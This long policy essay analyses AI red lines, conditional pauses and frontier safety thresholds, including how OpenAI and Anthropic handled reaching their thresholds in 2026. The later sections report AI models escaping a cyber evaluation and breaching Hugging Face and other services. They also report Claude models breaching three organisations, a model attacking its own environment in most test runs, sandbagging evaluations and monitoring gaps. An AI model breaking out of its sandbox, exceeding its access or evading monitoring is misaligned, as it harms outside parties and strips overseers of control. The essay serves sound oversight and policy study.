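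Measurement error can also make a red line trigger late. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that factor equals almost five months of progress. A cautious regulator would therefore lower the trigger in the example from 20 hours to about nine.

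Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) challenges these charts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. It finds that real work is messier than test tasks and that AI manages much shorter stretches of it. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If ability doubled once a year, it would double only once during a twelve-month response, and a modest margin would be enough. However, Naam had little comparable data from Anthropic, and METR's study of that company found that progress was speeding up.

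The formula would underestimate the overshoot if progress sped up during the response, because it assumes a constant doubling time, d. If the doubling time fell from four months to two halfway through a twelve-month response, the overshoot would be almost 23-fold instead of eightfold. A halt at the end of the response would stop further growth, but someone could still steal or misuse the more capable model.

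### The 2023 debate over conditional pauses

This dispute is older than the Global Call. In the autumn of 2023, a few months after the letter demanding a six-month pause, contributors to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong argued over whether to stop immediately or wait for a trigger. Anthropic had just published the first frontier safety policy, and several people wanted every developer, and eventually every government, to adopt something like it.

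Supporters of a conditional pause thought it would produce better safety research, because researchers would have more powerful models to study by the time it began. They expected support for a pause to grow as the evidence became clearer, so a later pause might also last longer. They also thought a condition tied to obvious harm would attract people who doubted that the danger was close, and would not require any company to give up what it was already doing. An Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy argued that governments could write such thresholds into law, whereas nobody had said what a general "pause" would require.

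Some supporters of evaluation-triggered pauses were as worried about AI as the pause advocates they were arguing with. One, who disclosed a family financial interest in Anthropic, wrote that if it were up to him the world would pause immediately. He backed evaluation-triggered pauses because he feared that campaigning for a full pause would lead to a partial one. A partial pause might restrict careful developers but not careless ones, or stop large training runs while other improvements accumulated.

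Pause advocates replied that the plan left too little time. One said that climate treaties take a decade or more to convene, and that arms control talks between just two countries take years to start and another three or four to finish, so negotiations that began when a model failed a test would come hopelessly late. The Anthropic researcher was confident that developers could scale up by at least two more orders of magnitude before disaster, and wanted enforceable rules in place within two generations of models. His critic answered that two generations was only a couple of years, and asked why anyone would wait until the last moment.

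Some advocates also wanted outside bodies to make developers demonstrate safety before each further step, because a company that pauses until it feels safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume as it did not to pause. They feared that governments would settle for thresholds, which would let developers carry on until somebody proved that a model was dangerous.

The supporters were right about what companies would accept, since leading developers promised thresholds at Seoul the following year. The pause advocates have the better record on timing. Two years after the debate, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* was still urging governments to agree on lines "before the window for meaningful intervention closes". However, the supporters had proposed dealing with the timing problem by setting the trigger well below the dangerous level.

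### Safety buffers and leading indicators

A safety buffer is the gap between the level at which a rule takes effect and the level that people fear. In 2023 one supporter of conditional pauses suggested stopping once an AI agent passed ten of the tasks in an early test of autonomous replication, long before it could survive on the internet unaided. A leading indicator gives warning by tracking something that tends to come before the dangerous ability, such as training compute or the share of AI research that AI performs.

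Preparation can also prevent some of the overshoot. Painter described frontier safety policies as a roadmap of the safeguards a company must have ready when each ability arrives. In his experience, writing such a policy leads companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers see that missing safeguards could delay the next model. This shortens the response. At a four-month doubling time, cutting the response from twelve months to three reduces the overshoot from eightfold to 1.7-fold.

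So a buffer is enough if ability grows fairly smoothly, tests can track it up to the trigger, and the response takes no longer than planned. Evidence from 2025 gives some support for the first condition. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress that year, perhaps to a time horizon of eight hours by August. Instead, the time horizon on METR's tasks doubled about every 135 days, compared with every 185 days in 2024. There was no very large jump, even though developers had completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's. At that rate, an eightfold buffer would have given a regulator about a year.

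AISI's figures from the following months are less comforting. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. A regulator planning for a twelve-month response would have chosen a buffer of about 2.8 times in November, but would have needed one of 5.9 times three months later. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend. The November buffer became too small because the rate of progress changed, which did not require a conceptual breakthrough.

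A sudden jump in capability is worse, because a model can pass both the trigger and the dangerous level between one test and the next. No response would then be quick enough, so the only protection is a buffer wider than the largest jump that might happen. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could know how large that jump would be. In a March 2023 article for TIME, he wrote that the key thresholds "may not be obvious", and that nobody could calculate in advance what would happen when. People who expect a jump usually cite recursive self-improvement, in which each model would help to build the next one sooner.

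In the 2023 discussions, a defender of Anthropic's policy said that testers who looked for early signs of an ability ought to notice them before the ability itself arrived. A critic asked how likely that was. The defender replied that more sensitive tests could make it as likely as anyone wanted, and called this an engineering problem. The reply seems fair for abilities that people already know how to break into parts, such as the steps of a cyberattack. It is much less convincing for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, or when models already score near the maximum on the tests.

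The critic also asked what a company should do if its researchers saw a 10% chance that the next fourfold increase in compute would push a model past the threshold. A company with a buffer would still face this decision, but at a lower level of ability, where a mistake would do less harm.

Wider buffers are harder to defend politically. A conditional pause was attractive largely because it would stop only plainly dangerous systems, but a trigger at one eighth of the dangerous level stops systems that look harmless. In the software example, a government would have to halt a developer whose model could do 20 hours of work for fear of one that could do 160. The companies would say, correctly, that nothing had gone wrong. The less a government trusts its measurements, the wider the buffer has to be, and a wide enough buffer would include today's models, making the conditional pause an immediate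 one. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is therefore about how much uncertainty to allow for.

Karl von Wendt, whose earlier list of red lines Manheim had used as an example, replied to the post that he meant rules on developers' decisions, not alarm signals that stop development once detected. Such rules could set how much compute developers may use for training and which safety tests they must run. A compute limit avoids most of the delays in testing and interpretation because it applies before training. But compute is only loosely related to danger, and a developer with better methods can train a more capable model with the same amount.

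Some proposals would move the triggers later. Painter suggested that once tests stop being informative, policies might rely on measures of how people use a model, or on incident reports, which The Future Society has also suggested. Reports of near misses could warn of worse to come, but if an ability can cause irreversible harm, the first incident may already have caused it.

### Waiting for a warning shot

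Many people expect governments to act only after a warning shot, an AI disaster large enough to frighten them but small enough to survive. This is the most extreme kind of lagging trigger, and most politicians are probably relying on it without saying so. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a LessWrong post that argues for an immediate halt, attributes the waiting partly to the gap between the harm AI does today and the harm it might do later.

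A warning helps only if it comes while people can still regain control. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, another LessWrong post, reports that a researcher, asked what would change their mind, said an AI would have to take control of a data centre. By then it would probably be too late. More optimistically, *Preparing for a warning shot* treats the old assumption that no meaningful warning would come as weaker than it used to be, because AI has developed more gradually and unevenly than early writers on the subject expected, with strong abilities next to surprising weaknesses. The incidents of 2026 fit that view, and one commenter on Grace's post wrote that there had already been "a fusillade of minor warning shots".

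Crossing a red line may also fail to prompt a response. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that smaller disasters will not by themselves persuade people to adopt safety advocates' proposals. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if humanity did use such a disaster to stop the race, it would probably be because people had already begun to worry about superintelligence. In a discussion titled *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a participant observed that developers had arguably crossed many earlier red lines without any slowdown. Manheim fears that each ignored line makes the next easier to ignore, so that even deaths from an AI-assisted chemical attack might be ignored too.

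MIRI (2024) proposes preparing the means to stop AI development before there is the will to use them. It calls this building the "off-switch" and says it would require tight worldwide control over the inputs to superintelligence. Manheim makes a similar but smaller proposal: governments should be able to monitor advanced systems and shut them down if they later find it necessary. Neither proposal requires agreement that present models are dangerous, and a supporter of red lines could accept both, because any red line needs someone able to enforce it. *Stop AI now* adds that haste is needed because AI companies grow richer and harder to stop every day.

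Grace goes further and would pause now, partly for practice. She argues that doing something once makes it much easier to do again, and that many people now withhold support because they think a pause is impossible. Her readers disagreed about the evidence. One doubted that the world was better prepared for a pandemic after Covid-19, since the restrictions had left behind organised opposition. Another pointed out that stopping AI research, unlike a lockdown, would barely disturb most people's lives. A third worried that a pause that came too early would discredit the next one if it let China catch up or was seen to prevent nothing. That reader put the chance that an early pause would help at about 50%.

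## Are the proposed thresholds set too high?

A red line can take effect on time and still permit too much. Even if tests detected every dangerous ability on the day it appeared and governments acted that evening, developers could still lawfully build anything that fell short of the line. Better tests and faster government action can fix delays, but they can't determine how high to set the threshold, which is a judgement about how much danger to accept.

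A dispute in November 2026 shows the difference. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, outlined a law to slow AI development. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), the law would include safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, answered that the industry could still get "dangerously close to the line". His objection was that the rules would permit too much even when they worked as intended, rather than that they would take effect late.

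### What developers could build just below each line

The most detailed thresholds are in the companies' frontier safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical also needs them during development. These levels may change, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

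The other two policies, version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), date from April 2026. For Google, the table summarizes the levels as they stood in 2025, before the company merged its rules on AI research with those on misalignment (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend). Words in quotation marks come directly from the documents. A zero-day is a software flaw still unknown to the people who could fix it.

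| Threshold | What triggers it | What a developer could still build just below it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI research** | | |
| OpenAI, High | Gives every OpenAI researcher the equivalent of a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Assistants as good as a competent junior engineer |
| OpenAI, Critical | "a superhuman research-scientist agent", or a "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months" | AI that equals the best human researchers and makes progress four times as fast |
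| Anthropic | AI able to "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year" | AI that makes progress 1.8 times as fast |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI that leaves people one essential step, or that costs several times as much |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Can replicate or "significantly" improve itself "without explicit human authorization" | Self-improvement at any speed, if a person approves it |
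| **Cyberattack** | | |
| OpenAI, High | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Tools that do most of the work for a skilled operator |
| OpenAI, Critical | Turns zero-days of every severity into working attacks on many well-defended critical systems with no human help, or invents and carries out a new attack on a hardened target from a general goal | A model that breaks into a few hardened systems alone, or into many with occasional help |
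| Google DeepMind (2025) | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale | Tools whose added harm Google judges less than severe |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | "Uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure | The same agents, kept inside the company |
| **Weapons of mass destruction** | | |
| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | Deployment of systems that "facilitate" their development | On a strict reading of "facilitate", very little |

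OpenAI's Critical level for cyberattack is high because a model must meet several conditions at once. Under the first alternative, a model that needed a person's help once per attack would fall short, even though giving that help would barely inconvenience an attacker. The second alternative, which Fortune (2026) also describes, would cover some of these models, but only if their strategy was new. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the level more loosely, as exploiting flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". A model that needs guidance at one step in ten meets that description but not the original one, and OpenAI decides which applies.

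The campaign's line on weapons is instead set too low. If any help counts as facilitating, a model that explains undergraduate microbiology might cross it. No government would enforce that reading, so in practice the threshold would depend on how much help officials chose to overlook.

Anthropic's threshold is also hard to judge because its wording has been ambiguous. After the company rewrote its policy in February 2026, readers pointed out that the phrase about two years of progress could mean doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the definition in version 3.1. The two readings differ widely because progress also depends on computing power and on waiting for experiments to finish. Anthropic staff reported 12-fold productivity to METR, while the company's AI was improving only about twice as fast.

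The action a threshold triggers matters as much as how high it is set. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite dropped that unconditional promise. OpenAI's Critical level is higher, but its policy still calls for a halt there. A developer may find it easier to accept a low threshold that requires a report than a high one that requires it to stop work.

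OpenAI has also weakened the consequence of crossing a threshold. Under its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI could release a model only if the model's risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The 2025 version let the company consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one, as Fortune (2025) reported. To use this clause, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. But OpenAI makes that last judgement itself, and the clause lets the least careful developer affect how much protection the others provide.

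### Five times faster, for several months

The harshest criticism concerns OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online post from spring 2026, argues that the level is too permissive and that nobody could tell when a model had reached it.

A model reaches the level by meeting either of two conditions. OpenAI calls the first, a superhuman research agent, a leading indicator. The critic sets it aside because it would give no warning until a model could already do AI research better than the best humans.

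The second condition, which OpenAI calls a lagging indicator, measures progress against the pace of 2024. A "generational" improvement is a step like the one from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. In the framework's example, AI shortens such a step to four weeks, which implies that it took about 20 weeks in 2024. The condition is met only if the company sustains this pace for several months. People fear self-improvement because AI might advance faster than anyone can check it, and this condition doesn't require the company to stop until that has been happening for months.

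If "several months" means six, the rule permits 30 months of progress at the 2024 pace, since AI would be advancing five times as fast. The critic estimates roughly three years. Six months would also allow six successive improvements as large as the one from o1 to o3, at four weeks each. These calculations assume that the speedup stops at five times the 2024 pace, but the critic expects it to reach ten or twenty. At ten times, the same six months would contain five years of progress.

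Anthropic's limit of twice its baseline pace looks much safer than OpenAI's limit of five times. Anthropic also uses 2018–2024 as its baseline, while OpenAI uses 2024 alone. METR's time horizons have grown faster since the start of 2024 than over the whole period since 2019, so OpenAI's bar is probably even higher than it looks.

The critic's second complaint, about measurement, partly undermines the first. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement, how to compare releases or how many months count as "several". Even the best-measured trend is uncertain. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better methods double the efficiency of pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) every 4.5 to 14.3 months. Such uncertainty is a bigger problem for a threshold of two times than for one of five. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up ran from below two to above it, so people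 could argue over whether the company had passed its own limit, but not over whether it had reached five. A lower threshold is safer, but measurements may be too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed it.

The post's main remedy is to have independent bodies make the decision. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported outside evaluations of biological risk by SecureBio and the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI. Irregular, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested its cyber abilities, and Apollo tested for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on tests). Self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluator.

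As a replacement threshold, the critic suggests a halt when METR's time horizon passes two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The critic calls the number somewhat arbitrary and says even this may be too permissive. If the time horizon doubles about every 3.5 months, the critic estimates, the world has about two years to prepare.

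That estimate seems too generous. METR counts the hours a skilled person would work, and two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. Starting from 16 hours, the longest horizon METR could then measure reliably, 330 hours is about 4.4 doublings away, or 15 months. Getting close to two years requires counting 24 working hours in each day. The proposal would also require tests about 20 times longer than METR could then measure reliably. Still, the proposed threshold is much better defined than the rule it would replace, because an outsider could in principle determine whether a model had crossed it.

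### One chance in 10,000

A threshold can also limit the probability of a disaster directly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 companies' policies, describes their purpose as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google define that level by an AI's abilities rather than by a number. In his argument with habryka, Segerie borrowed a numerical limit from nuclear power and aviation, a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe each year.

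A one-in-10,000 chance of disaster each year comes to almost exactly 0.1% over ten years (1 − 0.9999¹⁰). Even the tenfold higher rate that Segerie was willing to accept would come to only about 1%. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 MIRI paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10%, which is a hundred times the lower figure. If the experts are right, a limit of this kind would be far stricter than any ability threshold in the table, and might stop development altogether.

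But the two numbers measure different things. Segerie's is a rate for one aircraft or power station, so the total risk grows with the number of them. If 20 AI developers each ran a risk of one in 10,000 a year, the total over a decade would be about 2%. The experts' figure covers AI as a whole, usually with no time limit, and may be conditional. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, assuming that AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents therefore gave less than 10% even on that assumption. Amodei's often-quoted range of 10–25% is for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which need not mean extinction.

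The disasters also differ in scale. US nuclear regulators use a one in 10,000 chance per year as a benchmark for severe damage to a reactor's core, an accident that may kill nobody outside the plant. The same yearly chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year. A regulator who tolerates less risk as the harm grows would want a much lower threshold for AI than for a reactor.

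AI developers have no failure statistics like those for nuclear reactors, so estimates of AI risk are mostly informed opinion, and it matters a great deal who makes them. Segerie suggested a red line against deploying any system with a "non-trivial" probability of killing everyone, and proposed that a panel of experts chosen by an international institution determine that probability. A developer's own staff would know the system better, but they would have a reason to report a low figure.

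Even an independent panel would need a rule for combining its members' estimates. Suppose nine of ten experts put the risk at 0.001% and the tenth puts it at 10%. The median is 0.001%, a tenth of the permitted 0.01%, so the system passes. The average is about 1%, a hundred times the limit, so it fails. The choice between the median and the average would in practice determine how strict the red line was. Experts on AI disagree at least this widely, which is a good reason not to base a treaty on a probability alone.

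Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would do enormous damage. They therefore propose a low limit on training operations, which inspectors can count. Their agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used. They concede that it would deprive the world of some useful AI, give up the American lead and impose losses on industry and investors. The argument for higher thresholds starts from these drawbacks.

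### The case for high thresholds

A lower threshold stops more harmless systems, and each unnecessary halt causes some loss. Let p be the chance of catastrophe if a developer continues, L the loss from that catastrophe and C the loss from halting. Halting is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, so the right threshold is p = C/L. If the loss from halting is a thousandth of the loss from the catastrophe, the developer should stop once the risk exceeds 0.1%. If extinction is an almost unlimited loss, as some people believe, the right threshold is tiny.

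The usual answer is that halting has dangers too. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. If q is the chance of catastrophe when one developer halts and its rivals continue, halting is worthwhile only when p exceeds q + C/L. With q at 2%, a developer that halted at a risk of 0.1% would raise the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 2%.

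This is a good argument for high thresholds in one company's policy but a weaker one in a treaty, because a treaty that stopped everyone would reduce q. Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, so they conclude that a halt has to cover all countries. OpenAI's clause about rivals follows the same logic. A company that would need a high threshold on its own could therefore accept a lower one if its competitors were bound by it too.

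High thresholds also keep useful systems legal, and developers can reserve the strictest rules for the worst dangers while applying milder ones earlier. Google DeepMind (2025) says that its critical levels identify the threats that warrant the most rigorous measures, and that it applies safety and security mitigations before a model reaches them. In April 2026 the company added a lower set, called tracked capability levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, welcomes these levels but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work similarly. A high line for halting is therefore compatible with caution, provided that the measures below it can contain a model that is almost at the line, which would be difficult for a model just short of OpenAI's Critical level.

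A higher threshold may also be easier to agree on. One commenter on the post about OpenAI's self-improvement threshold wanted to stop immediately, arguing that each new model shortens the path to superintelligence and makes a pause more restrictive. The reply was that an immediate pause would be ideal, but a future red line is more politically acceptable than one that applies today. This is plausible, since companies have signed on to thresholds they had not yet reached. The risk is that a line chosen because nobody expects to reach it soon will offer no protection until someone does.

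According to Common Dreams, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, has pointed out that the only bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October 2026. It would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models unless they posed imminent catastrophic harm, a higher threshold than any in Anthropic's own policy. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, object to judging models case by case, whatever the threshold, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear that companies would continue dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval".

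OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's outline, proposes a series of thresholds that continues into superintelligence. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, and the criteria for the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal would also limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and that limit could rise as confidence in safety grows. OpenAI would base the thresholds mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but has not proposed a number.

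OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity scores, the proposed measure, are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's Greek news report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A model could therefore become much more capable without approaching the limit. Even a perfect measure would not satisfy those who want superintelligence prohibited, because all but the first few of OpenAI's thresholds might lie above the point where they want development to stop.

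## What happened in 2026 when AI developers reached their own thresholds?

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each concluded that it had reached a threshold in its own frontier safety policy. This is the closest thing so far to a test of red lines, though an easy one because each company controlled its own rule. OpenAI reached its cyberattack threshold and delayed a model by a few weeks while it added safeguards. Anthropic reached its threshold for AI research, but it had dropped its promise to stop at that point in February. Both companies also paused work during the year, but only one of those pauses resulted from a threshold alone.

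### OpenAI's model reaches Critical

OpenAI had expected its models to get better at cyberattacks. It wrote in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High, the level that calls for safeguards before release. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cyberattack capability.

At the next level, Critical, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified adequate standards for its safeguards. The safeguards must then "sufficiently minimize" the danger. An internal committee advises on whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

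On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. It continued developing the model but paused internal work on it that did not yet meet a new, stricter set of security controls. It also began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, including during training and testing.

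Eleven days later, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems. It was also holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. The new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

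OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold, after tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. In the same announcement it judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release, and it began releasing the model on 3 September. Only a small group of testers received the most advanced cyber functions. OpenAI warned that the safeguards in everyone else's version might mistakenly interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*).

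The threshold therefore delayed Astra but did not stop it. OpenAI released the model 27 days after first saying that it could not rule out Critical ability. In practice, "halt" meant halting only what lacked the new controls. This reading is defensible, because the framework lets work resume once OpenAI has specified adequate standards, and a company with its standards ready could meet that condition on the day it reached the threshold. OpenAI also declared Astra Critical only when it could declare the safeguards adequate, so it never officially had a Critical model without an approved way to continue.

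OpenAI did not update its framework as early as it had expected. In April 2025 it expected to do so before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still planning the update, and on 1 September it judged Astra by the 2025 definitions.

The 2023 version of the framework would have set a clearer test than the phrase "sufficiently minimize", which does not specify how far the danger has to fall. It allowed OpenAI to release only models whose remaining risk was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing only those at "high" or lower. If Astra had started at "critical" on that scale, its safeguards would have had to lower its risk by two levels before release.

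OpenAI's evidence that it had done enough comes mostly from its own tests. OpenAI reported that when testers tried to get round the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving separate filters to catch it. Another test gave models a chance to attack the systems around them instead of doing a very hard task. Sol tried this in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

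These are large improvements, but outsiders have confirmed little about them. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety evaluator, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

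### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic changed its rule before it reached the threshold. The original policy had worked at least once, in May 2025, when Anthropic activated stronger safeguards aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. The policy allowed the release of a model past the corresponding threshold only with those safeguards. Anthropic adopted them as a precaution, without being certain that its models had passed that threshold.

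Version 3.0 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. It dropped the implied promise to pause and turned Anthropic's commitment to protect its models against theft by states into a recommendation.

Anthropic gave several reasons. The thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the danger was low, but the tests did not show that the danger was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial to help settle the question, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had acted slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards also looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research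 organisation RAND had described its highest standard for protecting models from theft as "currently not possible".

Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI report another reason: the old policy gave the company a motive not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause.

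The old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy, though he accepted that readers could easily think it was binding itself. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that in almost every conversation he had had with Anthropic employees about the policy, they had described it as an explicit commitment to which he should hold the company. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz counts the promise not to go ahead when that would be dangerous among the commitments Anthropic abandoned.

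The rewrite also removed a threshold that Anthropic was close to reaching. Under the old policy, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic had polled 16 of its staff on whether Claude Opus 4.6 met this threshold. Version 3.0 kept only the higher threshold, which was two years of progress in a single year, and turned the affirmative case into a recommendation for the industry. In May, METR reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey that was too small and poorly framed.

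In exchange, Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, including on some models that it uses only internally, and a list of public safety goals on which it grades its own progress. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed one of these goals in October, nearly three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its biological weapons filters. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, disliked the rewrite at first. They later decided that the company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it would not follow.

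### The threshold for AI research

Anthropic reached the remaining threshold nine months later. On 10 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, it told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions of the filing. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. In the third version it reported that it had met the threshold. The day before that filing, Anthropic had stated that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

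The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration. This is better than waiting for benchmark results, which lag behind the research. But Anthropic did not publish the forecasts, so readers cannot judge whether the finding came early or late. METR had calculated that the private version of Anthropic's August report implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, against a threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking it had not.

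Reaching the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. The policy commits it to safety goals such as keeping central records of its critical AI development and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The policy sets out stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic does not commit to taking them alone. The Future of Life Institute condemned the company for racing towards AI that can build itself (Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen*).

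Anthropic did slow down 20 days later, on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pre-training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic wanted to meet a higher standard of security and alignment before training began. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026).

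### What set off the pauses

Companies stopped or postponed work at least seven times between July and November. The table lists each pause with the reasons the company gave or the events that preceded it.

| Company and date | What stopped | How long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Breach of Hugging Face |
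| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The breach and Astra's possible Critical rating |
| OpenAI, 7 August | Work on Astra without the new controls | Varied by task | Astra's possible Critical rating |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks | Breaches of three organisations |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model reached the internet |
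| OpenAI, September | Planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Indefinitely | Poor results in internal safety tests |
| Anthropic, November | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | A decision to raise safety standards |

The July breach had the greatest effect. The models that escaped from OpenAI's cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services (Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also traces the August slowdown to the escape. OpenAI named both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating as causes, but later said the two-week pause followed the breach.

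Anthropic's pause came within weeks of a similar disclosure. In late July, the company revealed that Claude models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests, Anadolu Agency reported. Anthropic described its pause a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company also wrote to Congress that the configuration, rather than misaligned goals, best explained the incidents, and later walked the letter back.

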